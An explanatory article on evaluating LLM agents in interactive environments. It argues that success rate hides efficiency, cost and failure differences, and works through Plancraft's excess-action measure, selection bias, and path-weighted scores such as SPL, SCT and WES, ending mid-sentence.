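# Why success rate alone is not enough to evaluate LLM agents in interactive environments

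## What does a success rate measure, and what does it leave out?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a system in which a language model's output determines the actions taken in an environment, such as a website, a computer terminal, a simulated kitchen or a video game. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks that every agent attempts under the same conditions. The main result reported for most of these benchmarks is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the goal. Two agents with the same success rate can still differ widely in the steps they took and in what they cost to run, so several groups of researchers have argued that success rate should not be the only measure.

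Much of the vocabulary comes from automated planning, an older branch of AI. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the next state for each state and action, an initial state, and a set of goal states $S_{\text{goal}}$. A plan solves the problem if its sequence of actions $(a_0, \dots, a_{n-1})$ takes the environment from the initial state to a state in $S_{\text{goal}}$. The goal test checks whether a state is in that set.

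An episode is one attempt at one task, from the starting state until a rule ends it. The agent works in a loop, and each turn is a step, usually one or more calls to the model followed by an action. Environment actions are those that can change the state of the environment, such as clicking "Buy". An agent can also use a step to write out its reasoning or look up a fact without changing the environment. The trajectory is the full record of observations and actions in the episode.

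For $N$ episodes, the success rate is

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[s^{(i)}_{\text{end}} \in S^{(i)}_{\text{goal}}\right]$$

where $s^{(i)}_{\text{end}}$ is the state in which episode $i$ finished, and the bracket equals 1 if that state passes the goal test and 0 if it does not. The number of actions, $n$, appears nowhere in the formula. A single average also hides whether an agent succeeds consistently: ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* relays a result in which GPT-4 solved about 61% of the tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of dialogues with tools, on a single try, but only about 25% on all of eight tries.

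### Two ways to craft a green bed

*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) recreates the crafting screen of the video game Minecraft, where a player combines materials into new items. The screen has 46 slots: 36 for storage, a three-by-three grid for ingredients, and one output slot where the product appears once the grid matches a recipe. The agent has two environment actions. It can move an item from one slot to another, or smelt an item by heating it in a furnace to turn it into something else.

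One task asks for a green bed. The agent starts with a cactus and a white bed, and four actions are enough:

1. Smelt the cactus, which yields green dye.
2. Move the green dye into the grid.
3. Move the white bed into the grid.
4. Move the green bed from the output slot into storage.

The inventory now contains a green bed, so the episode counts as a success. These four actions are the reference solution, a known way to complete the task that other runs can be compared with. Four may not be the minimum, because the rules appear to let an agent save a move by smelting the cactus directly into the grid.

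Suppose a second agent spends 21 actions shuffling unrelated items between storage slots and then performs the same four. All 21 moves are valid, and Plancraft does not penalise valid actions that achieve nothing. The total of 25 actions is also within its limit of 30 steps, so the second agent also scores 1. Over a hundred such tasks, both agents would have a success rate of 100%, but the first would take 400 actions and the second 2,500.

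Dagan and colleagues report a real but milder case than the hypothetical 25-action run. They asked Llama 8B, a small open model, to craft light gray glazed terracotta, which takes a single smelt. The model produced a false recipe that involved making dye from a black bed, and it moved an item it did not need. It then smelted the right item, so the success rate counts the run as a full success.

A success rate also hides differences between failures. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with more than a million products, in which an agent reads a shopper's request and buys something. One request is for a sneaker that meets four requirements: it copes with rain, has soft soles, is black and blue, and costs less than 90 dollars. An agent that buys a sneaker that is suitable except for its colour meets three of the four and earns a reward of 0.75, but it counts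 as a failure in the success rate, just like an agent that bought nothing. The paper's best model had an average reward of 62.4 on a 100-point scale and a success rate of 28.7%, so its failures averaged about 47 points.

### The argument in Plancraft

Dagan and colleagues make their case against relying on success rate in one paragraph of their introduction. It contains several claims, some stronger than others.

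They begin by distinguishing a valid plan from a good one. A success shows that the agent's actions led to the goal, but not that they did so efficiently. This follows from the formula, and the green bed example supports it. Even this claim may overstate what a success shows, because any sequence of actions that ends in a goal state is a valid plan in the sense that Cao and colleagues use. That includes the terracotta run, where the model's stated reasoning was wrong. A success is therefore evidence of what the agent did, but weaker evidence that it had worked out what to do.

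Environments also differ in whether they let an agent continue after a wrong action. In WebShop a purchase is final, so buying the wrong product ends the episode. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) sets household tasks such as putting a pan on the dining table, and a failed command there only produces the message "Nothing happens", after which the agent may try again. The paper's agent searched for an alternative wording whenever a command failed. Without this fallback, its success rate in the text version of the tasks dropped from 40% to 19% in familiar rooms. The fallback would have been useless if the first failed command had ended the episode. A success rate therefore partly reflects the rules of the environment, and readers cannot tell how much from the percentage alone.

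A success rate also leaves out expense. Each additional run of the model takes time and costs money. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares several prompting methods on ALFWorld, all using the same OpenAI model. A method that samples several lines of reasoning and takes a vote succeeded on 57% of tasks and cost $105. ReAct, which alternates reasoning with action, had the same success rate but cost $152. The model and the dollar amounts are long obsolete, but since both methods used the same model, the difference in cost comes from the number of tokens they consumed (tokens are the fragments of text for which providers charge).

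Larger gaps appear when the model also changes. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists results on 165 questions from *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for assistants that browse the web and use tools. One agent answered 58.2% correctly for $73, and another answered 57.6% correctly for $1,686, which is one fewer correct answer at 23 times the price. The agents used different models and different harnesses (the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and limits), so the extra spending cannot all be attributed to extra steps. Whatever the cause, someone choosing between the agents by success rate alone would see them as roughly tied.

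Dagan and colleagues argue that reporting only success introduces a bias into the dataset, because it implies that a solution is "easily verifiable, yet difficult to obtain". One GAIA question fits this description. It starts from NASA's astronomy picture of the day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. The agent has to find the picture, identify the smaller astronaut, look up the NASA astronaut group that person belonged to, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space, excluding anyone who never flew. The expected answer is "White; 5876", a surname and a number of minutes. Finding it takes a series of searches, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result, but checking it only requires comparing two short strings.

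Mialon and colleagues chose this design deliberately and liken it to proof of work, in which a computer has to solve a laborious puzzle whose solution is easy to verify. Benchmark designers still take this approach. The guidelines for *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of web-research questions about Korea, call for annotators to write questions that are hard to answer by direct search but have answers that are easy to verify.

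Plenty of the work people might give an agent has no short correct answer. Mialon and colleagues give the example of a book written by an AI, and no string comparison can determine whether a book is good. Human judges become less practical as the output gets longer, and a model used as a judge may have subtle biases, such as preferring whichever option it sees first. If the field ranks agents by success rate, it will tend to rank them on questions with easily checked answers and leave out tasks like writing a book.

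A success rate needs a goal test that is practical to run, so solutions must generally be easy to check, but they don't have to be hard to find. A success rate can be computed on trivial tasks, but designers avoid them because every agent would score near 100%, making the rate useless for ranking. The claim is therefore too strong as a statement about what a success rate assumes, and is best read as describing a pressure on which tasks designers choose.

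Some outcomes are also easier to check than others. WebShop's program compares a purchase with attributes hidden from the agent, and it applies text-matching rules so that an agent cannot satisfy a request for butter by buying plant-based meat with the same labels. This is a workable but indirect measure of whether a shopper would be satisfied.

Adding a measure of efficiency to a benchmark does not remove the bias toward tasks that take planning to solve but are easy to check. Dagan and colleagues criticize such tasks, but the solvable tasks in their own benchmark, Plancraft, are of this kind. Making a green bed takes some planning, while a glance at the inventory confirms that it is there. Their efficiency measure averages over successful runs only, so it depends on the same goal test. In Plancraft, it is hard to verify that no shorter plan exists, or that no plan exists at all.

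A success rate computed only on solvable tasks does not measure whether an agent can recognise an impossible one. Real requests are sometimes impossible, and an agent that cannot recognise this will waste steps attempting them. Dagan and colleagues therefore made 17% of their tasks impossible by removing key materials from the inventory.

### Why success rate became the standard

The researchers who helped to spread success rate had practical reasons for using it. Yao and colleagues wanted an environment for training agents as well as testing them, and training requires feedback on a very large number of episodes. They therefore wanted feedback that was "automatically computable", without people to judge each run. A program can check whether a purchase meets every requirement thousands of times at almost no cost.

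A success rate also puts very different systems on one scale, so readers can compare them without knowing how they work. In WebShop, a simple rule that searches for the shopper's exact words and buys the first product listed succeeded 9.6% of the time, compared with about 29% for the best learned model and about 59% for human experts. Shridhar and colleagues used success rates to test whether an agent learns more from interacting with a text world than from studying recorded demonstrations. When they moved both kinds of agent into a visual simulation of familiar rooms, the interactive learner succeeded on 19% of tasks and the other on 6%. The interactive learner also did better when partly completed goals earned partial credit, scoring 31% against 15%. For this question, and with a gap this large, counting actions would have added little.

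ALFWorld took its household tasks from an earlier benchmark, ALFRED, which reported partial credit as well as scores adjusted for the length of an expert's path. ALFWorld's main results include partial credit but not the path-length adjustment.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) ran 27 language models through eight environments to standardise their evaluation as agents. It used success rate for operating-system tasks, database queries and the ALFWorld household tasks. In the other five environments, it scored the overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones, the reward from a card game or a shopping task, progress through a puzzle, or the correctness of single steps while browsing. Dagan and colleagues are therefore only partly right to cite AgentBench among the benchmarks that focus on success rates. Their broader complaint still applies, though, because most of the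 other scores also measure what the agent achieved without regard to how long it took.

Other surveys of the field support this. Some months before Plancraft appeared, Huang and colleagues found that existing interactive environments mainly used the final success rate to measure performance, and they called for finer-grained evaluation. ICLR Blogposts still describe success rate or the percentage of completed tasks as the main metric in most agent benchmarks, with the number of steps and the token cost among the auxiliary metrics.

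Success rate is also convenient because it needs no reference solution. A goal test can confirm that a green bed is in the inventory without any knowledge of how to make one. To call 25 actions wasteful, an evaluator must first find a shorter solution, and must do the same for every other task in the benchmark. Dagan and colleagues compare Plancraft with thirteen earlier datasets and credit only three of them with a planner. They had to write Plancraft's planner by hand.

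## What does comparing agents with a handcrafted planner show?

The planner gives each solvable task in Plancraft a reference solution, so an evaluator can count the extra actions in a successful run. Dagan and colleagues made this comparison for seven language models and a fine-tuned version of one of them. It reveals differences that success rate does not measure, but they average it over successful runs only, so some very weak models look excellent.

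### The experiment

On each turn in Plancraft, the agent receives the name of the item to craft and the contents of the inventory, either as text or as an image of the Minecraft screen. The text version lists every item with its quantity and slot. Both environment actions, move and smelt, take a source slot, a target slot and a quantity. Some recipes work with the ingredients anywhere in the grid, while others require a pattern, such as the small V of glass that makes glass bottles. TextCraft, an earlier Minecraft benchmark, has a single "craft" command that replaces these steps. In Plancraft the agent has to place the ingredients itself, so plans are longer and there are more chances to waste moves.

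To build a task, Dagan and colleagues chose a target item, traced its recipe back to raw materials, and put those materials in the inventory along with 4, 8 or 16 distractors that the plan does not need. They kept only tasks that their planner could solve within 30 steps. The main results come from a subset of 117 test-set tasks, of which 20 were impossible and 97 were solvable (40 easy, 20 medium and 37 hard). Each model attempted every task five times, so each made 485 attempts at solvable tasks. An attempt that had not succeeded after 30 steps counted as a failure.

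The models also ran with different sets of extra tools. One tool lets the model write out a thought, and another looks up a correct recipe for an item. A third lets the agent declare a task impossible and stop. The results discussed here come from runs without this third tool.

### How the planner works

The planner first looks for a short sequence of recipes and only then works out the individual actions:

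1. It builds a graph that links each item to its possible ingredients, and discards recipes that cannot contribute to the target.
2. Starting from the initial inventory, it applies a recipe whose ingredients are available, updates the inventory and repeats. It follows one chain of recipes to its end before backing up to try another, a method known as depth-first search.
3. It stores the results for situations it has already examined so that it does not search them twice (memoization), and it keeps the shortest chain that reaches the target. If it has found nothing after 30 seconds, it stops.
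4. It converts each recipe in the chain into moves and smelts.

The chain for the green bed has two recipes. The dye recipe becomes a single smelt, and the bed recipe becomes three moves.

Searching over recipes keeps the problem manageable. With 976 items, 46 positions and quantities of up to 64, the number of possible inventories is enormous, and Dagan and colleagues think classical planning methods require too much computation for all but the simplest tasks. However, the shortest chain of recipes may not give the fewest actions. The planner converts each recipe into actions separately, so it never moves a smelted item straight into the grid for the next recipe. It also smelts items one at a time and does not combine moves when two recipes share an ingredient.

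Glass bottles show how much this can matter. The recipe needs three pieces of glass. If the agent starts with sand, the planner would need seven actions under the limits just described: three smelts, three moves into the grid and one move to collect the bottles. *How²* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2025), a follow-up study, gives a plan for the same item that smelts all the sand together and takes five actions. Smelting each piece directly into its square of the grid would reduce the total to four.

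An agent can therefore beat the planner, which is why its creators call it handcrafted rather than optimal. The to-do list on the package's page at PyPI, the public index of Python software, still includes bringing the planner closer to optimal.

### Counting excess actions

The comparison with the planner produces one number for each model, the average excess over its successful runs:

$$\text{Excess actions} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{succ}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{succ}}}\left(P_i - P_i^{e}\right)$$

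Here $N_{\text{succ}}$ is the number of successful runs, $P_i$ is the length of the agent's plan in run $i$, and $P_i^{e}$ is the length of the planner's plan for the same task. Dagan and colleagues call this "Action Efficiency", although a lower number is better.

The four-action route to the green bed has an excess of 0, and the 25-action run has an excess of 21. A run that saved a move by smelting the cactus directly into the grid would have an excess of −1. Negative values can offset positive ones, so an average near zero could come from a model that matches the planner every time, or from one that sometimes takes fewer actions than the planner and sometimes takes more.

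### Three measures that disagree

The table shows selected results. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the numbers are useful mainly for seeing how the measures behave.

| Model | Extra tools | Success rate | Excess actions | Average plan length | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | think, search | 0.67 | 3.95 | 16.99 | 38.0k |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | think, search | 0.41 | 0.39 | 20.31 | 60.0k |
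| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | none | 0.40 | 0.14 | 20.29 | 56.5k |
| Llama 70B | none | 0.18 | 2.38 | 25.57 | 76.3k |
| gpt-4o-mini | none | 0.07 | 0.48 | 28.12 | 82.1k |
| Llama 8B | none | 0.04 | 4.38 | 29.06 | 88.9k |
| Gemma 3 12B, from images | none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.96 | 137.7k |

In the first two rows, Llama 70B has the higher success rate and uses fewer tokens, but the fine-tuned Llama 8B takes a tenth as many excess actions.

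The gap in success comes largely from the search tool. Llama 70B succeeded 26% of the time when it could write out thoughts but not look up recipes, and 67% when it could do both. The fine-tuned model called the tool only about once in every twelve runs. Dagan and colleagues had trained it on the planner's plans for 1,145 tasks, which contained only moves and smelts, and it rarely took any other action.

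That training also helps to explain the low excess. The model learned to imitate the planner, and Dagan and colleagues then scored it on how closely its plan lengths matched the planner's, so its score of 0.39 partly measures imitation. On a task it knows, the model will tend to reproduce the planner's route, including any moves a better plan would avoid.

Llama 70B's 3.95 is probably not all wasted moves, either. Dagan and colleagues define plan length as the number of environment actions, which should exclude thoughts and lookups, but their figures suggest that the count includes both. When Llama 8B was allowed to write out thoughts, it did so about 11 times per run. Its average plan length barely changed, from 29.06 to 28.80, while its token use fell from 88.9k to 68.3k. If all 28.80 steps had been environment actions, the model would have read about as many inventory descriptions as before,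 plus its own thoughts, and token use should have risen. The paper attributes the drop to models seeing fewer observations. The simplest explanation is that thoughts used up some of the 30 steps and were counted in the reported plan length.

Llama 70B averaged 4.8 thoughts and 2.5 lookups per run, while the fine-tuned model averaged about 0.1 of both combined. Much of the difference in excess steps could therefore come from reading and reasoning that did not change the inventory. It makes sense to exclude those steps when measuring wasted moves, but to count them when measuring delay.

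Token use depends heavily on how often a model fails. A failed run continues to the step limit, and the history the model has to process grows with each step. The fine-tuned model failed on 59% of its attempts and Llama 70B on 33%, so the fine-tuned model used more tokens on average even though its successful runs were shorter.

### The problem with averaging over successes

With only the two environment actions, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 0.48 excess actions, compared with 2.38 for Llama 70B. Dagan and colleagues take this to mean that gpt-4o-mini is efficient when it succeeds. But it succeeded on only 16% of its attempts at easy tasks and on none of its 285 attempts at medium and hard ones. Its average plan length implies that the tasks it solved took the planner no more than about two actions on average. Llama 70B's average includes medium tasks, which take more moves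 and so give a model more chances to make mistakes.

The extreme case is Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, when it works from images. Its excess is a perfect 0.00, so it would come first in the table if models were ranked by excess actions alone. But its success rate also rounds to 0.00, which over 485 attempts means one or two successes.

Suppose a benchmark has ten easy tasks and ten hard ones, and an agent's average excess counts only the tasks it solves. Agent A matches the planner on every easy task and fails every hard one, so its average excess is 0. Agent B also matches the planner on every easy task, but it solves the hard ones too, using four extra actions on each, so its average excess is 2. B has the worse score even though it did as well as A on the easy tasks and solved ten more. If B gave up on the hard tasks, its score would improve to 0.

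This is selection bias, because each agent's average covers only the tasks it solved, and its ability determines which tasks those are. Any measure computed only on successes, such as the average time or cost of a successful run, has the same weakness. One response is to use success-gated scores, which give a failed episode zero.

The 30-step limit also distorts the average excess. If the planner needs 25 actions for a task, a successful run can exceed that by at most 5, because a run that needed 31 steps would count as a failure and drop out of the average. On a one-action task, the excess can reach 29. The average therefore leaves out the most wasteful plans, and it leaves out more of them on long tasks.

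The excess is still informative. Llama 8B, with the same tools as gpt-4o-mini, also solved only easy tasks, but its excess was 4.38. The tasks it solved were probably a little longer, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. It also produced 6.85 invalid actions per run, compared with 1.53 for gpt-4o-mini, which is independent evidence that it was clumsier.

Which tasks each model solved also seems to matter less for the top two models in the table. If every failed run lasted 30 steps, the published averages imply that the planner needed about 6.6 actions for the tasks Llama 70B solved and about 6.0 for those the fine-tuned model solved. These lengths are similar, so the difference of 3.56 excess actions probably comes more from imitation and from how Dagan and colleagues counted thoughts and lookups.

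### Average plan length has the opposite fault

An obvious way to avoid the selection problem is to average plan length over all runs, failures included. Dagan and colleagues report this number as well. Without the option to declare a task impossible, a failed run lasts until the limit of 30 steps, so the average splits into two parts:

$$\bar{L} = \text{SR}\cdot \bar{L}_{\text{succ}} + (1-\text{SR})\cdot 30$$

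where $\bar{L}_{\text{succ}}$ is the average length of the successful runs. The fine-tuned Llama 8B with no extra tools has a success rate of 0.40 and an average plan length of 20.29. Its failures contribute 0.60 × 30, or about 18 of the 20.29 steps. The remaining 2.3 come from its successes, which lasted about 5.7 steps each.

Efficiency therefore has almost no effect on average plan length. If the fine-tuned model's plans had been as short as the planner's on every success, its average would have fallen by only 0.06. Raising its success rate by one percentage point, without changing the length of its successful plans, would have lowered the average by about 0.24.

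The same pattern appears in the text-based results. Across the 21 combinations of model and tools without the option to declare a task impossible, success rate and average plan length have a correlation of about −0.99, so success rate closely predicts average plan length. Excess actions can still differ when both of these measures match. With no extra tools, gpt-4o-mini and the text version of Gemma 3 12B both have a success rate of 0.07 and an average plan length of 28.12, but their excess actions are 0.48 and 0.85, respectively.

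### Comparing agents on tasks that both solved

A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that both agents solved. Call this set $S_{AB}$, and for each task in it let $\bar{P}_i^{A}$ and $\bar{P}_i^{B}$ be the average lengths of the two agents' successful runs. The difference between them is then

$$D_{AB} = \frac{1}{|S_{AB}|}\sum_{i \in S_{AB}}\left(\bar{P}_i^{A} - \bar{P}_i^{B}\right)$$

A positive result means A used more actions than B on the same tasks. In the made-up example, $S_{AB}$ contains the ten easy tasks, and the result is correctly 0 because the agents performed identically on them. B's extra successes appear in the success rate.

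The planner's plan lengths cancel out of this formula because they are the same for both agents on each task. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two agents takes fewer actions therefore doesn't need a planner. Finding out whether both agents are wasteful still requires one, since two agents that each take 25 actions to make a green bed would have a difference of 0.

This comparison is limited because the shared set of tasks can be small and leans toward easy ones. On average, gpt-4o-mini solved only about six of the 97 tasks in each of its five passes, so it could be compared with Llama 70B only on a handful of very short plans. The result would give little indication of how the two models handle long tasks. Chance also affects the comparison, because a model that solves a task once in five attempts may have found a short route by luck. Reporting the number of shared tasks and how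 often each agent solved them would let readers judge how much these problems affect the result.

Ranking many agents is harder. Comparing them only on tasks that every agent solved can leave very few tasks if one agent is weak, and including Gemma 3 12B with image input would leave at most two. Comparing agents two at a time keeps more tasks, but A can beat B, B beat C and C beat A, because each pair is compared on a different set of tasks that both solved.

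### Newer models on Plancraft

Later studies have run stronger models on Plancraft but judge them differently. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 Plancraft tasks. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time on average, while teams of agents averaged between 17.0% and 34.6%. The researchers measured efficiency by dividing the success rate by the number of turns relative to a single agent's, so they compared agents with another agent's run rather than with the planner's solution.

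The 56.8% does not show that these models are worse than Llama 70B, which scored 67%, because Kim and colleagues limited single agents to 10 iterations per task, while the original limit was 30 steps. In their example of a successful run, the agent makes a diorite wall with a lookup, one move and a "craft" command. The original interface has no such command, and the same wall would take six moves into the grid and a seventh to collect it. The example may be abbreviated, but an action count from one version would not carry over to the other.

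*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) used Plancraft to study teams of GPT-5.4 agents. Improving the prompts of three agents produced a success rate of 44.2% with 6.0 million tokens, while improving the prompts of the whole team produced 41.5% with 8.0 million. Improving three agents' prompts was better on both success and token use, but neither measures the length of the teams' plans.

In a follow-up, Dagan and colleagues used the planner as a teacher. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on about 20% of tasks alone and on 59% when it could ask for exact instructions. They measured success, recognition of impossible tasks and how often the agent needed help, but not excess actions, so the excess-action results for Plancraft still come from the older models.

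Those models are a poor guide to how well current ones plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 newly created tasks based on an international planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them and the best conventional planner solved 234, while GPT-3.5, a much older model, solved none. If models reach a similar level on Plancraft, they will fail fewer tasks and the selection problem will shrink. Excess actions will then become more informative at the same time as success rates bunch together near 100%.

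## How can success and path length be combined in one score?

Averaging excess actions over successful runs rewards an agent for failing hard tasks. A success-gated score avoids this by keeping every episode in the average. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores up to 1, depending on how its length compares with the reference solution's. In the earlier example of two agents and twenty tasks, suppose the planner needs 16 actions for each hard task. The agent that solved each hard task with four extra actions scores 16/20, or 0.8, on those tasks and averages 0.9 overall. The agent that failed them averages 0.5, so the more capable agent now has the higher score.

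### Plan quality in planning competitions

An early attempt at such a score came from the International Planning Competition, which has compared planning programs on shared problems since 1998. Long and Fox (2006), in *The international planning competition series and empirical evaluation of AI planning systems*, write that three things matter in such a comparison, namely how fast a planner works, how many problems it solves, and how good its plans are. Drew McDermott, who organised the first competition, wrote a complex formula in advance to balance these factors, but the competition abandoned it before the first round was over. Later organisers balanced the factors intuitively. They also came to care more about plan quality and less about speed, partly because a different compiler or a programming tweak can change a running time measured in seconds.

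By 2008 the competition had a formula again, for planners that do not guarantee the best possible plan. The International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* gave each planner 30 minutes per problem and ignored how much of that time it used. The planner's total was

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{solved}} \frac{C_i^{*}}{C_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of its plan for problem $i$ and $C_i^{*}$ is the cost of a reference plan. If every action costs the same, a 20-action plan earns half a point when 10 actions would do. An unsolved problem adds nothing, and the highest total wins.

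The organisers tried to find an optimal plan for every problem to use as the reference. Where they could not, they used the best plan that they or any competitor had found. Seipp (2019), in *Planner Metrics Should Satisfy Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, shows that this fallback can let a third planner reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose planner X solves two problems with plans that cost 5 and 4, and planner Y solves them with plans that cost 4 and 5. The best known plans cost 2 and 4. X scores 2/5 + 4/4 = 1.4 and Y scores 2/4 + 4/5 = 1.3, so X is ahead. If planner Z then solves the second problem with a plan that costs 1, X's total falls to 2/5 + 1/4 = 0.65 and Y's to 2/4 + 1/5 = 0.70, which puts Y ahead even though neither planner has changed its plans.

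The reversal happens because a shorter reference plan shrinks every score on that problem by the same factor, so the problem counts for less in the total. X had done better on the second problem and lost most of that advantage. Later organisers addressed this by finding optimal reference plans for most problems without using the competitors' results, according to *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024). They kept the ratio and used a competitor's plan as the reference in very few cases.

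### Success weighted by path length

Robotics researchers adopted nearly the same formula for navigation, in which a robot, usually a simulated one, has to reach a place or an object inside a building. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, set out the recommendations of a working group that wanted one summary number for comparing agents. They proposed Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL:

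$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode $i$ and 0 if it fails, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. The $\min$ caps each episode's score at 1, so an agent gains nothing if its path is shorter than $\ell_i$. The shortest path is measured around walls, because a robot can be a metre from its goal in a straight line and still have a long way to travel.

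Anderson and colleagues give three examples:

- An agent that succeeds in half its episodes, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5.
- An agent that succeeds in every episode but takes twice the shortest path also has an SPL of 0.5.
- An agent that succeeds in half its episodes and takes twice the shortest path has an SPL of 0.25.

The examples that score 0.5 show that doubling the length of every path lowers the score as much as failing half the episodes. The paper gives no reason for treating the two as equivalent.

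The formula also works for other agents if path length is measured in actions instead of metres. In the green bed task, the four-action run would have an SPL of 1 and the 25-action run an SPL of 4/25, or 0.16.

Anderson and colleagues described SPL as "rather stringent" and expected 0.5 to be a good score in complex buildings that the agent had not seen before. They suggested measuring human performance on each dataset to learn what a good score would be.

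### Known faults of SPL

*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) listed four problems with SPL that specialists understood but others might not. One is that SPL, like success rate, scores all failures the same. A robot that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the permitted distance from its goal gets zero, as does a robot that never moves.

They also point out that SPL can be noisy. Imagine a robot that follows almost the same path every time but stops just inside or just outside the permitted distance by chance. If its path always earns the ratio $q$ when it succeeds, and it succeeds with probability $p$, then the variance of its score in one episode is

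$$\text{Var} = q^2\,p(1-p)$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.5$, the average over 100 independent episodes has a standard error of 0.045, so two evaluations of the same robot could easily differ by several points. Batra and colleagues conclude that evaluators need many episodes, which is good advice. But the noise comes from the success term, and the success rate has a standard error of 0.05 in the same situation, so going back to it would not reduce the noise.

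A detour of the same length also lowers SPL more on a short path than on a long one. In one dataset described by Batra and colleagues, shortest-path lengths range from 1 metre to 30 metres. A one-metre detour reduces the score to 0.50 on a 1-metre path and to 0.97 on a 30-metre path. Batra and colleagues therefore advise against comparing SPL between datasets, or parts of a dataset, with very different path lengths. The same problem would arise in Plancraft, where one unnecessary move would halve the score for light gray glazed terracotta, which needs a single smelt, but would lower the score for a 25-action plan by only 4%.

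SPL also doesn't penalize turning on the spot, because turning adds nothing to the length of the path. A robot can spin through a full circle to look around before every move and still get a perfect SPL. Similarly, LLM agents can write out a thought or look up a recipe without changing the environment, so anyone adapting SPL to them has to choose whether $p_i$ counts every step or only environment actions, as with Plancraft's plan lengths.

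### Replacing distance with time

Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, respond to the free turning by measuring time. Their score for one episode, SCT, is

$$\text{SCT} = S\,\frac{T}{\max(C, T)}$$

where $C$ is the time the robot took and $T$ is the shortest time in which it could have reached the goal, given its top speeds for driving and turning. In their main simulations, robots drove at up to 0.25 metres per second and turned at up to 10 degrees per second. A full turn on the spot therefore took at least 36 seconds, long enough to drive nine metres. SPL ignores that delay and SCT does not.

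The shortest path can also be slower than a longer one. Yokoyama and colleagues compared robots that had to stop in order to turn with robots that could steer while moving. Both kinds had the same top speeds, but the steering robots took wider, smoother corners. The comparison used only the 87% of test episodes that all six trained agents had solved, to remove differences in success rate. On a 100-point scale, the steering robots had an SCT of at least 88, compared with about 72 for the robots that stopped. Their SPL was lower, at about 90 compared with 95.

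A small test with a real robot in an apartment gave similar results. Over six runs each, the steering version averaged 48 seconds and the stopping version 74. The steering version had a longer path (7.0 metres against 6.8) and a lower SPL (89 against 91). The difference in SPL is small compared with the variation between runs, but the difference in time is much clearer.

Across all test episodes in Yokoyama and colleagues' study, one of the stopping robots succeeded 94.2% of the time and had an SPL of 88.4, while the best steering robot succeeded 98.8% of the time and had an SPL of 88.1. A reader who saw only the SPL would conclude that the two were about equally good, and would miss that the steering robot reached the goal more often while the stopping robot took shorter paths.

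SCT's formula has the same structure as SPL's, so it keeps several of SPL's limitations, although Yokoyama and colleagues present it as an answer to all of them. Near misses still score zero, chance failures still add noise, and a ten-second delay still lowers the score more on a short trip than on a long one. SCT is also harder to compute because the fastest route depends on how the robot moves, and the researchers had to write a search algorithm to estimate it. SCT does improve on SPL for users who care about time, because it measures time instead of path length.

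### Penalising long failures

In both SPL and SCT, a failure scores zero whether the agent gives up at once or continues to the limit. For someone waiting for a result, the difference is considerable. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, study agents that operate desktop software, and they mention one that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. They worked out a short human solution for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, an existing benchmark, and proposed a Weighted Efficiency Score (WES) that also depends on the length of failed runs. In the notation used for SPL, it is

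$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\bar{p}_{\text{fail}}}{M}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of steps in the human solution, $p_i$ is the number the agent took, $\bar{p}_{\text{fail}}$ is the average number of steps in the agent's failed runs, and $M$ is the step limit. The first bracket is SPL without the cap. The second is a multiplier that falls toward zero as failed runs use more of the limit.

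According to Abhyankar and colleagues, a multiplier of 1 means that an agent completes most tasks or fails very quickly. Failing quickly does bring the multiplier close to 1, but completing most tasks does not, because the multiplier depends on how long the failures last, not on how many there are. Suppose one agent solves 99 of 100 tasks as efficiently as the human solution and uses its whole budget on the last one. Its first bracket is 0.99 and its multiplier is 0, so its WES is 0. A second agent that solves one task just as efficiently and gives up on the other 99 after one step each ranks higher. With a limit of 50 steps, its WES is 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098.

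The formula also gives an agent a strong reason to stop trying. Suppose the agent with 99 perfect successes has one task left, which the human solution completes in 10 steps and the agent would need all 50 to attempt. If the agent quits after one step, its WES is about 0.97. If it uses all 50 steps, its WES is about 0.99 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The full attempt therefore raises its expected score only if its chance of success is above about 98%.

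An earlier version of the paper did not have this flaw because it reported successes and failures as two separate numbers. The failure number was the share of the step limit used on each failed task, averaged over all tasks and given a minus sign. The agent with 99 successes would have scored 0.99 and −0.01. A single score could keep this information by weighting the penalty by the failure rate:

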